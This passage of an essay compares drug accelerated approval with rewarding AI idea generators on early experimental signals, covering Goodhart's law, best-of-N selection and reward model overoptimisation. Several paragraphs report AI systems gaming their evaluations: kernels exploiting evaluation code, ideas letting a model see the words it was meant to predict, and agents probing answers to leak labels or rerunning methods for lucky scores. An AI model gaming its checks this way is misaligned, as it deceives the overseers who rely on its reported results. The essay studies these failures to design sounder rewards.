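An AI laboratory could reward research ideas in the same way. Suppose an idea generator proposes a change to an optimiser, and the change beats a tuned baseline in a small model. The laboratory gives the idea a provisional reward of 0.3. It has already booked a larger run for four weeks later and written down how much improvement will count as success. If the idea succeeds in that run, the laboratory adds 0.7 to the reward. Otherwise, it takes back the 0.3.

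Now suppose that the generator can propose two kinds of ideas. Fragile ideas usually do well in small experiments but seldom hold up in large ones. Sturdy ideas pass the small experiment less often but are much more likely to last. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Fragile ideas | Sturdy ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing the small experiment | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that a passing idea succeeds in the larger run | 10% | 60% |
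| Average reward if every passing idea gets its larger run | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Average reward if no larger run takes place | 0.24 | 0.12 |

With the larger runs, training favours sturdy ideas by three to one. Without them, it favours fragile ideas by two to one, because the provisional reward has quietly become permanent. If the laboratory tests a random share $q$ of the passing ideas and lets the rest keep their 0.3, the average rewards are

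$$\text{fragile: } 0.24 - 0.16q \qquad \text{sturdy: } 0.12 + 0.12q$$

These are equal at $q = 0.12/0.28 \approx 0.43$. The laboratory therefore has to test at least 43% of the passing ideas before training starts to favour the sturdy ones. (An algorithm might choose which ideas to test better than chance does.)

Letting the provisional reward expire whenever the larger run misses its deadline removes this threshold. Fragile ideas then earn $0.08q$ and sturdy ones $0.24q$, so sturdy ideas earn more however few runs take place. Accelerated approval has the opposite default, since a drug stays on the market until somebody removes it. However, expiry also means that good ideas lose their reward when the laboratory runs out of computing time.

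Taking back a reward is also harder than withdrawing an approval. By the time the larger run finishes, the first reward has influenced four weeks of later ideas, and a penalty of 0.3 doesn't undo that. To undo it, engineers would have to restore a saved copy of the generator and repeat the training with the corrected reward. This is a good reason to keep the provisional part small and the wait short.

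If the larger test never comes, the burden falls mostly on people who had no say in the delay. Naci and colleagues estimate that 30,374 Medicare patients (17%) received drugs for uses that later lost approval, and that early access to all the drugs cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion. The companies were paid in the meantime. A company may also be unable to afford the test. Replimune won accelerated approval for a melanoma treatment in August 2026, and full survival results are due in 2030. Asianet Newsable's *Replimune's First Commercial Drug Arrives* reports that the company expected its existing money to last only into early 2027, although sales or new investors could extend that.

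In an AI laboratory, the team training the generator saves computing time by skipping the larger runs, but this harms the engineers who later build on the generator's ideas when those ideas fail at full scale. The laboratory can prevent this by setting aside computing time for the larger run before it grants the provisional reward.

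## What selection among many candidates does to a surrogate

A surrogate that works well enough for judging a handful of candidates can fail when it is used to pick the highest scorer among thousands. When the FDA considers a drug for accelerated approval, it judges one drug, and the drug stays the same whatever the agency decides. Drug companies do screen huge numbers of molecules in the laboratory, and chemists modify the promising ones, but few reach patients. Training an idea generator with Si and colleagues' 128 ideas per batch would produce more than 10,000 candidates in eighty batches, and the generator would adapt to whatever earns a reward.

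### The best of N candidates

Suppose that every idea has a surrogate score $S$ and a true value $V$. Both follow a normal distribution and are measured in standard deviations from the average idea. If their correlation is $r$, then

$$V = rS + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,E$$

where $E$ is a standard normal variable independent of $S$. It stands for everything that affects the idea's value but not its score.

An engineer now generates $N$ ideas and keeps the one with the highest score. This choice uses only $S$, so the winner's $E$ is still zero on average. The winner's expected true value is therefore

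$$r \times m_N$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Number of ideas | Winner's average score ($m_N$) | Average true value if $r = 0.3$ | Average true value if $r = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.30 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 |

More candidates always help here, but not by much. Going from 10 ideas to 10,000 makes the winner only two and a half times as good. The winner's score also greatly overstates its quality. With 1,000 ideas and a correlation of 0.3, the winner scores 3.24 but its true value is 0.97. With 100 ideas, there is about a 22% chance that the winner is worse than an average idea.

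The formula assumes independent ideas, so the benefit of a large $N$ shrinks if training makes the generator's ideas more alike.

### A better surrogate or more candidates

With 100 ideas, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the winner's average value from 0.75 to 1.00. If the correlation stayed at 0.3, the engineer would need about 1,400 ideas to reach the same average.

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, found a similar trade-off in a model of drug discovery. They measured what share of the molecules that passed a test would go on to succeed, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the table. Over much of the range they examined, a 0.1 increase in the test's predictive validity (its correlation with the later outcome) improved this share more than screening ten times as many molecules did. In some cases, it could offset a hundredfold difference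 in the number screened.

Scannell and Bosley were trying to explain why drug research had become less productive while its tools improved. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. Yet during the 1980s and 1990s alone, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. They suggest that the most predictive laboratory and animal models led to good treatments and so were no longer needed, which left researchers working on diseases with poorer models. They calculate that a small drop in predictive validity, meaning how well a model's results correlate with results in patients, could have cancelled the benefit of having more molecules to test. It isn't known whether this happened, because hardly anybody has measured these correlations, and they call such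 estimates educated guesses at best.

When a surrogate already correlates strongly with the true outcome, testing more candidates can help more than improving the surrogate. Raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the winner's average value by a third, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it by only an eighth. With 100 candidates, the second improvement raises the average from 2.01 to 2.26, while testing 1,000 candidates at 0.8 gives 2.59. Scannell and Bosley also found that testing more candidates helps mainly when predictive validity is already high. The DataDecide results correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.8, so a laboratory choosing among similar data recipes might do best to test more of them. For a weaker signal, such as a language model's opinion of a proposal, improving the signal probably comes first.

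### One bad idea in a thousand

All of this assumes that score and value are related in the same way for every idea. Suppose instead that one idea in 1,000 is bad, such as a change that leaks test answers into training. These bad ideas score about 4 on the surrogate, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and are worth −1. For the other 999, score and value are distributed as before, with a correlation of 0.3.

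| Number of ideas | Chance that a bad idea wins | Winner's average true value | The same without bad ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 9% | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 59% | −0.17 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 97% | −0.94 | 1.16 |

With ten ideas, the bad kind hardly matters, because the batch seldom contains one. A batch of 10,000 contains about ten bad ideas, and the highest-scoring one usually outscores every ordinary idea. If all the bad ideas scored exactly 4, one would win 73% of the time, because an ordinary idea sometimes scores higher than 4. The winner's average value peaks at about 0.6, with between 50 and 100 ideas. With 1,000, the engineer would get a higher average value by picking an idea at random than by picking the winner.

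An ordinary check of the surrogate would miss this, because the bad ideas lower the overall correlation between score and value only from 0.30 to 0.29. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. A flaw confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of scores has little effect until the number of candidates approaches $1/\delta$, which is 1,000 in this example. Testing a surrogate on a few hundred ideas therefore can't show that it is safe for choosing among 10,000.

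Reinforcement learning can reach the same point without drawing 10,000 ideas at once. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses an idealised version in which training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\beta S}$, where a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. Applying this to the example gives the following results.

| Strength of optimisation ($\beta$) | Share of ideas that are bad | Average true value of all ideas |
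|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 40% | −0.04 |
| 3 | 85% | −0.71 |

At $\beta = 3$, most of what the generator writes is bad, although the average score has kept rising.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Its popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

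The gap between 3.24 and 0.97 in the first table is regressional Goodhart. Selecting for a high score also selects for luck, so the chosen candidate's true value tends to fall short of its score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. It makes selection less useful but, in the normal model, never harmful.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the highest scores come from a region where the usual relationship between score and value no longer holds. The bad ideas in the second example and the GPU kernels that exploited Sakana's evaluation code are both instances of this.

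Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on a measure, or on something connected to it, and this breaks the measure's link with the goal. Examples include raising HDL cholesterol with a drug and the hypothetical generator that learned to add detailed settings to every proposal. If such an intervention also does direct harm, the result can be the surrogate paradox.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In research, a team that needs an impressive result has a reason to leave the baseline untuned. A trained model can be an adversary in this sense only if it has goals of its own. The Sakana exploit can be explained without such goals, since an evolutionary search keeps whatever scores well.

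### Rewards that rose while performance fell

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models. A reward model is a model trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so a large reward model, the "gold" model, stood in for people. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised answers against the smaller ones. The gold score first rose and then fell. For the best of $n$ answers, it followed

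$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the smaller reward model. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of optimisation above.) The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Because $d$ grows so slowly, a peak at 34 answers would put the return at about 75,000. Gao and colleagues had fitted this curve to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted an experiment with up to 60,000.

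They also showed that regressional error with normally distributed noise can't make the gold score fall, and they attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Larger reward models and more training data improved gold scores, so a more accurate surrogate could withstand more optimisation.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues looked for the same pattern in small artificial worlds, such as a grid that a software agent moves around. They trained agents on blends of the true reward and an unrelated one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward eventually fell as optimisation increased. That percentage depends on how they built the worlds and blends, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs elsewhere.

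Their explanation is that an agent can at first improve both rewards at once, but eventually can gain more of one only by giving up some of the other. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which the value of a result is the sum of two qualities, $x$ and $y$. Limited resources mean that $2^x + 2^y$ can't exceed 20, and neither quality can fall below zero. Someone who measures only $x$ and maximizes it ends with $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$, for a total of about 4.25. This is an improvement if they started from $x = y = 2$, where the total is 4, but a loss if they started from $x = y = 3$, where it is 6. The same reward could therefore improve a poor idea generator but make a good one worse.

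*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) reports the closest test on research ideas so far. Ye and Benton trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write 1,000-word plans for the first experiment in an AI safety project. Haiku also graded the plans, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for a human expert. Training on Haiku's grades at first raised Opus's scores too, but within a few hundred steps Opus's scores began to fall. Even when stopped near the peak, this training achieved only 39% of the gain from training directly on Opus's scores. Nobody ran the planned experiments, so the scores measure how promising the plans seemed, not whether the ideas worked.

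Other recent training runs had answers that could be checked. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its answers were 86 words longer on average and cited more sources. On a set of 320 questions, 141 of its answers went from right to wrong after training, and only 4 went from wrong to right. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a milder case in which a search agent's partial-credit reward held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

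These cases show that the problem is real, but not how common it is, because researchers have more reason to write about a striking failure than an uneventful run. Gui and colleagues studied best-of-$N$ selection more systematically, using public data on five kinds of task with up to 32 answers per question. They found few declines, all in code generation. That is reassuring about choosing among 32 answers, but pools that small couldn't reveal a flaw affecting one answer in 1,000. The declines in code generation may be relevant to research ideas, which usually have to be turned into code, but an execution reward runs the code, whereas these reward models only rated it.

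Gui and colleagues also ran a test with 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When one reward model scored the answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at the best of 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at the best of 256. When the model was also given the questions, accuracy did not clearly decline. Both comparisons used the same answers, so the poorer surrogate caused the drop.

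An imperfect reward doesn't have to produce a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that adds the same constant to every score, which makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking correct. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible patterns as optimisation increases: the true reward may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Aouad and colleagues tested selection from up to 8,192 answers and found that the best achievable gains grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the amount of training data. They compare this to picking from normal draws with noisy information, which is similar to the first example above.

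Selecting less aggressively can reduce the damage. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot control, selection increasingly favoured actions with overestimated scores as the number of candidates $N$ grew. Choosing at random, with better odds for higher scores, helped modestly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that a pessimistic correction to the scores kept performance improving as $N$ grew. The rationale for such corrections is that reward models fail on answers unlike those they were trained on. When the candidates are research ideas, a correction that penalises unfamiliar ones may also remove the most original.

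### Differences between drugs and ideas

One advantage AI researchers have over drug developers is that they can easily repeat a small software experiment, which can help more than testing extra candidates. Suppose half the variation in scores is luck that differs from run to run. Running each of 100 ideas four times and averaging the scores raises the correlation with true value from 0.30 to 0.38, so the winner is worth 0.95 on average. Running 400 ideas once each takes the same number of runs and gives 0.89. But repetition improves only what Scannell and Bosley call reliability, and does not correct a consistent bias in the small experiment.

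A false success in research also usually leads to wasted money rather than deaths, so a laboratory can reasonably screen ideas with a surrogate that would be unacceptable for approving a drug.

Engineers can change a faulty reward the day they discover the fault, whereas the FDA took 30 months to remove Makena. Repairing the generator takes longer. Ye and Benton found that the damage from over-optimising a model was difficult to reverse.

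Medicine has a clearer final outcome than research does, because doctors can agree on whether a patient has died. Whether an idea holds up in its intended setting depends on the model size, the baseline and the amount of tuning, and researchers may disagree about all three, as they did with Muon. Ye and Benton count alignment research among the "fuzzy" tasks without an objective check, and they used a language model's grade as the outcome. Universities have often used publication or citation counts, and Neth points out that a department can raise its publication count by flooding journals with variations of the same paper.

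If the supposed final outcome is just another score, a surrogate's high correlation with it shows only that two surrogates agree. Scannell and Bosley describe this problem in drug discovery, where a laboratory test can seem successful because the candidates it selects do well at the next stage of testing, even though they do no better in patients. The mistake eventually shows up in a clinical trial, but there may never be an equally clear test of a research idea.

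## Idea generators trained on early experimental results

The easiest intermediate reward to obtain for a research idea is a judgment of how promising it looks. Several groups have run experiments instead, partly because reviewers were poor at predicting which ideas would work.

### How well reviewers predicted results

For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, 43 researchers each carried out one idea about language processing, chosen at random from ideas on topics they knew. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. The researchers could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Each spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper on the results. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the papers out of 10, using much the same form that earlier reviewers had used to score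 the ideas alone.

| Average score | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before they were carried out, but lower on all four afterward. Their larger drop is statistically significant, but chance could explain the final human lead in an analysis that counts each idea once. Poor execution is unlikely to have caused the larger drop, because reviewers rated the two groups about equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, although people spent somewhat less time on the AI ideas (94 hours against 113).

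Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. For the AI ideas, excitement before execution had a moderately negative correlation with excitement afterwards. Judged promise therefore did poorly on the easier of medicine's two tests, individual-level association with the outcome. A generator trained on such judgements would mostly learn to write appealing proposals. Newer models may write ideas that hold up better when executed. The outcome was also still an opinion, though one about finished experiments.

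### Searching with an automated executor

Si and colleagues replaced the human researchers with their automated executor, which has a language model write the code for each idea and runs the experiment once GPUs are free.

The mathematics task began with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a GRPO training program that brought it to 48.0% accuracy. An idea's reward was the highest accuracy the model reached on validation questions at any point in the run. In the other task, the reward was one divided by the small language model's error after 25 minutes. An idea whose code failed received a reward of zero in both tasks.

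They first used these scores to guide a search, without retraining the generator. In the second round, half of the new ideas were variants of earlier ones that had beaten the baseline, and the other half had to differ from earlier ideas. The share of variants then grew. Each model proposed 50 ideas a round for mathematics and 80 for the language-model task, over ten rounds.

| | Baseline | Best idea from the search | Best human entry |
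|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in mathematics | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to reach the target error | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human entries came from a Stanford class, where the mathematics task was an assignment, and from the public speed contest. The search chose its winner from hundreds of scores, each the highest reached during a run, so 69.4% probably slightly overstates the method's performance. This overstatement could explain the 0.6-point lead over the best student, but it could hardly explain the 21-point gain over the baseline.

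The second row includes a check on a surrogate. The search optimised error after 25 minutes instead of the contest's own measure, which was time. Si and colleagues then timed the winning idea under the contest's rules, and its better surrogate score went with a shorter time. This is only one idea, and the best human entry was still more than nine times as fast.

Claude-4.5-Sonnet's winning idea for mathematics was to remove two of GRPO's standard components and tune the settings carefully. Si and colleagues say only that this works better in their setup. In the language-model task, Claude-4.5-Opus won by changing the trained model's design, tuning the settings and averaging the model's parameters over the course of training.

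An idea can also score lower than it deserves in a single run. The proposal to reward a system for giving varied answers to the same question resembles a method that other researchers had recently published, but accuracy fell to 19.2% when the executor ran one version of it. The idea may not suit this task, or the bonus may have been too large or the code poor, but the reward is the same in each case.

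### Why reinforcement learning favoured easy ideas

Si and colleagues then used the scores to train a generator, the open model Qwen3-30B. Its average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of training in mathematics, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds in the language-model task. But the reward for the best idea in each round fluctuated with no upward trend, which matters because one excellent idea is usually more useful to research than many adequate ones.

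The generator had also started to repeat itself. The number of its 128 ideas for the language-model task that were one of two simple changes rose from 51 at the beginning to 119 by the end. These changes were replacing one standard normalisation layer with another and averaging the model's parameters over training. The search's best recipe did include averaging, but a batch with 119 near-copies gives far fewer chances of an unusually good idea than 128 independent proposals would.

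The reward explains much of this. Because failed ideas score zero,

$$\text{average reward} = \text{share of ideas that run} \times \text{average score of those that run}$$

The language-model baseline had an error of 3.255, so an idea that merely matches it earns $1/3.255 = 0.307$. If every working idea had done exactly that, an average of 0.194 would mean that 63% of the ideas ran, and 0.246 would mean that 80% did. The entire improvement could have come from fewer crashes. (Si and colleagues translate it into a fall in average error from 5.150 to 4.066, but those figures are the reciprocals of averages that include the zeros.)

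| Result of the idea | Reward, language-model task | Reward, mathematics task |
|---|---|---|
| The code fails | 0 | 0 |
| Matches the baseline | 0.307 | 0.480 |
| Matches the best idea from the search | 0.318 | 0.694 |

In the language-model task, getting the code to run adds about 27 times as much reward as going from the baseline to the best idea found. A trivial change that runs 95% of the time and has no effect would get an average reward of 0.292. An idea as good as the best one found would need to run 92% of the time to match that average. In mathematics, it would need to run only 66% of the time, because good ideas raise the reward further above the baseline.

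Si and colleagues found signs of this pressure in the generator's reasoning, the text it writes before each proposal. Among ideas from the first 20 rounds, the 30% with the longest reasoning ran less often than the 30% with the shortest. Reasoning also became much shorter as training went on. They suspect that longer reasoning leads to more complicated ideas. That explanation is consistent with the reward, but a correlation can't establish it.

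The loss of variety probably has causes other than the zeros. Reinforcement learning of this kind maximises the average reward, so it does not directly favour keeping a risky idea that occasionally does very well. Si and colleagues point to similar losses of variety in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check. They also trained the generator on a single prompt per task, so it was never given a new situation that called for a different idea.

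The researchers tried three remedies on the mathematics task. Showing the generator earlier ideas and their results brought no clear gain. A bonus for length stopped the reasoning from getting shorter, but the total reward didn't rise. Penalizing ideas that resembled the previous round's kept variety steady, and rewards generally rose, but not markedly faster than without the penalty. The researchers stopped all three runs early, so these results provide little evidence about whether the remedies would help over a full training run.

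A different failure occurred in early development, when some ideas changed the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which words it can use, so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict. Like the memory exploit in Sakana's kernels, this gave an excellent score for work the program hadn't done. Si and colleagues locked the evaluation settings and made the model predict one word at a time. For the mathematics task, they kept the validation code in a file that the executor couldn't change.

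No such repair addresses whether the gains hold at larger scale, because the reward included no results from larger models. Si and colleagues didn't test this. As with Muon's speed-up, a gain at 124 million parameters can't show whether larger models would benefit too.

### Paying only for improvement

A different reward gives no credit for changes that run but don't improve the score. In *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an idea generator for contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictor from a dataset. A separate model writes the code and can call the generator for a suggestion when progress stalls. The generator receives a reward of 1 if the next attempt scores higher than the current one, 0 if it doesn't or the code fails, and −1 if the suggestion is in the wrong format.

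This early signal covers a single step. Zhang and colleagues measured the final outcome, the contest score after up to 50 steps, on 51 contests they had not used in training. They scaled the scores from 0 for the worst human entry to 100 for the best. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the code, training the 8-billion-parameter generator raised the average from 53.2 to 58.4 and the best of three runs from 56.6 to 63.1. Training also raised the average from 25.2 to 29.8 when a much weaker model wrote the code. These results are decent evidence that one-step gains carried over to complete solutions on new problems.

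They also sorted the ideas into six broad types and found no collapse. Suggestions about feature engineering (deriving more useful inputs from the raw data) rose from 13% to 21% of the total, while suggestions about model training fell from 32% to 28%. This shift is desirable because feature engineering had more often been effective. The generator may still have repeated itself within a type. Training used 1,000 different situations from ten contests instead of one prompt, so the reward may not be the only reason the ideas stayed varied.

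On 22 easier contests, the coding model averaged 69.7 alone and 80.1 with suggestions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It averaged 75.0 when the researchers replaced those suggestions with a fixed sentence telling it to keep improving its solution. The fixed sentence thus produced about half of the gain, which suggests that good advice accounts for only part of it. The reward is also the same for tiny and huge gains, so it doesn't train the generator to favor ideas that lead to huge ones.

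Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, wanted to train a generator of ideas for improving language models, but testing every idea would have cost too much. They estimated that a typical training run would need results for 25,600 proposals, which at 45 GPU-hours each would take 1,152,000 GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million. Instead, they had a second language model read the records of real experiments and predict how much each proposal would reduce the error. The generator also received a bonus for less common kinds of proposals, and repeated proposals ranked below all valid new ones.

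Related work from the same institutions suggests that such predictions can be useful. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), which used more than 2,600 experimental records, reports that knowledge from real experiments improved the rank correlation for untested changes by 0.27. But Lin and colleagues found that a predictor with a fixed set of records eventually ranked the generator's proposals worse than chance. They therefore periodically ran some of the proposals the predictor rated highest and added the results to its records.

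The final outcome was the error measured when the researchers trained models on tasks held out from the generator's training. For ordinary language models, the average proposal increased error by 7.94 thousandths of a bit per byte before the generator was trained and reduced it by 17.06 afterward. The best of four proposals reduced error by 11.39 before training and 23.40 afterward, whereas the best proposals had not improved for Si and colleagues. Even after training, 39% of proposals made the model worse.

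When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the same generator only on proposals that had reduced error in real experiments, it did worse than with their full method. Its average proposal increased error by 22.95 thousandths, which was also worse than with no training. The full method also helped with a family of models not used in training. These experiments show whether predicted gains become real in new small-scale runs, but not whether they do in models hundreds of times larger.

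### Retesting the methods that Claude found

Anthropic has done more than most to find out whether AI-found methods transfer. Its first study gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model acts as the teacher of a stronger one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each method by the performance gap recovered:

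$$PGR = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{student's score with correct labels} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

If the teacher scores 60% and the student could reach 80% with correct labels, a method that brings the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

The Claude agents read their results and chose what to try next, but nobody retrained them. After 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, their best method scored 0.97 on a dataset of people's preferences between chat answers. Two of the researchers had earlier reached 0.23 in seven days by tuning existing methods. The agents could submit unlimited attempts, so they were in effect using the test questions to guide their search.

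Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how the two best methods performed on new data. The best scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still about double the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse, because it relied on the student already having a good idea of the answer, which the student lacked in coding. The best method's success on mathematics is good evidence that it doesn't work only because of the quirks of one dataset.

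The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report describes it as one of the best, with a PGR of 0.78 compared with 0.97 for the top method. Wen, Qiu and colleagues think they may not have elicited a strong enough signal from the production model, since they tried only one simple way of asking it to choose between answers. The trial therefore shows that this one method failed to transfer, but not how the top method would have done.

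In this study, ideas became less varied even without reinforcement learning. When all nine agents started with the same instructions, they soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the student learn from its own answers. Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction prevented this and led to better results. Some agents also bypassed the research task. One changed its answer to a single question at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. The researchers disqualified such entries.

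*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a second study, used a wider range of early signals. Claude Opus 4.8 agents developed methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Each method had about 30 minutes to train a small model. The agents then saw the method's results on three to five benchmarks, each scored as the share of the possible improvement achieved, and tried to raise the geometric mean of those scores.

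A method that achieves 90%, 10% and 10% of the possible improvement on three benchmarks has an ordinary mean of 37% but a geometric mean of 21%. A method that achieves 30% on each scores 30% either way, so it ranks below the first method under the ordinary mean but above it under the geometric mean. If a method does no better than the untrained model on even one benchmark, its total is zero, so an agent can't win by exploiting one test and ignoring the others.

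The gains transferred well. For all ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also did better in nearly all comparisons under Petri, an automated audit in which a simulated user tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. The Petri result is the least affected by selection, because the researchers used the hidden benchmark, not Petri, to choose among the leading methods. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

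The wider set of benchmarks may explain the better transfer, and that last comparison supports this explanation. But the two studies also used different agents and problems, and transferring to a model 4.7 times as large is a much easier test than transferring to a production system.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner then ran an experiment in a setting closer to production. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising the Petri score itself this time, so the result is not an independent check on whether the model would behave well in use.

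Variety declined only slightly over the ten searches, although the agents often settled on one family of methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The researchers also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning an unchanged method to get a lucky score. Luck also raises the winning score in honest searches, because the winner is the best of about 150 noisy results, but retesting removes much of that advantage.

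### Protein recipes in larger vessels

Idea generators can learn from both software and laboratory assays if they use the results. An earlier study found that several language models hardly used them. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tested whether models use feedback from experiments that switch off genes to find which ones affect a cell. Every model did worse when the earlier results were hidden, so they had been using the feedback. A system trained specifically to learn from results did better than these models did with feedback.

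Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The task was to make a fluorescent protein cheaply from the contents of broken-open bacteria. GPT-5 proposed recipes, robots mixed them, and the measured amount of protein went into GPT-5's prompt before the next round but was not used as a training reward. In six months, the laboratory tested about 29,500 recipes.

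The early signal was the yield and cost of 20-microlitre reactions in 384-well plates. The researchers then retested leading recipes in plates with larger wells and in tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen. The small-scale search led to an improvement in tubes. The best recipe there made protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and its yield was 27% higher.

The recipes ranked differently in 384-well plates and in tubes. Of the six that Smith and colleagues list, the cheapest in tubes had the lowest yield in the plates, at 0.29 grams per litre. Another recipe yielded 0.78 in the plates but 2.77 in tubes, where the cheapest recipe yielded 3.04. The plate measurements were noisy, and six winners can't show how well plates predict tubes across thousands of recipes. But the researchers would have been unwise to keep only the top plate result. In one round,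 they chose a varied set of good recipes to retest.

All the tube reactions were only 20 microlitres, and the main search used a single protein, so it isn't yet known whether the saving holds in larger volumes or for proteins that people want to sell. The comparison with the published recipe is also slightly uneven. The recipe's cost and yield came from the earlier paper, but partway through the project Ginkgo's staff switched to a different DNA template and improved the way they prepared the bacterial extract. Some of the 40% saving may come from those changes.

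## Combining early signals with checks on final outcomes

Most of the idea generators described so far learned only from early signals. When researchers ran bigger tests, as Smith and colleagues did with their protein recipes, they did not use the results to change the training reward. A laboratory that can run a few large experiments could use them to correct the reward during training. Statisticians and computer scientists have developed methods that could help, but apparently no one has published a test of them on a real idea generator.

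### Paying for progress and taking it back

Shaping means giving a learner extra rewards along the way, so that it doesn't have to reach a distant goal by luck. In one well-known failure of careless shaping, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving toward a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. It requires an estimate of progress, called a potential, for every situation the learner can be in. Each step then pays

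$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi(s)$ is the potential before the step and $\Phi(s')$ the potential after it. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A cyclist paid in this way loses on the way out what it gained on the way in.

Suppose every research project has three steps and starts with a potential of 0.2, and the discount factor is 0.9. A fragile idea does well in the first two experiments, while a sturdy one starts badly. The potential drops to zero after the full-scale test because the project is over.

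| Step | Fragile idea: potential after the step | Fragile idea: discounted payment | Sturdy idea: potential after the step | Sturdy idea: discounted payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.1 | −0.110 |
| Medium-sized experiment | 0.8 | 0.198 | 0.4 | 0.234 |
| Full-scale test | 0 | −0.648 | 0 | −0.324 |
| Total | | −0.200 | | −0.200 |

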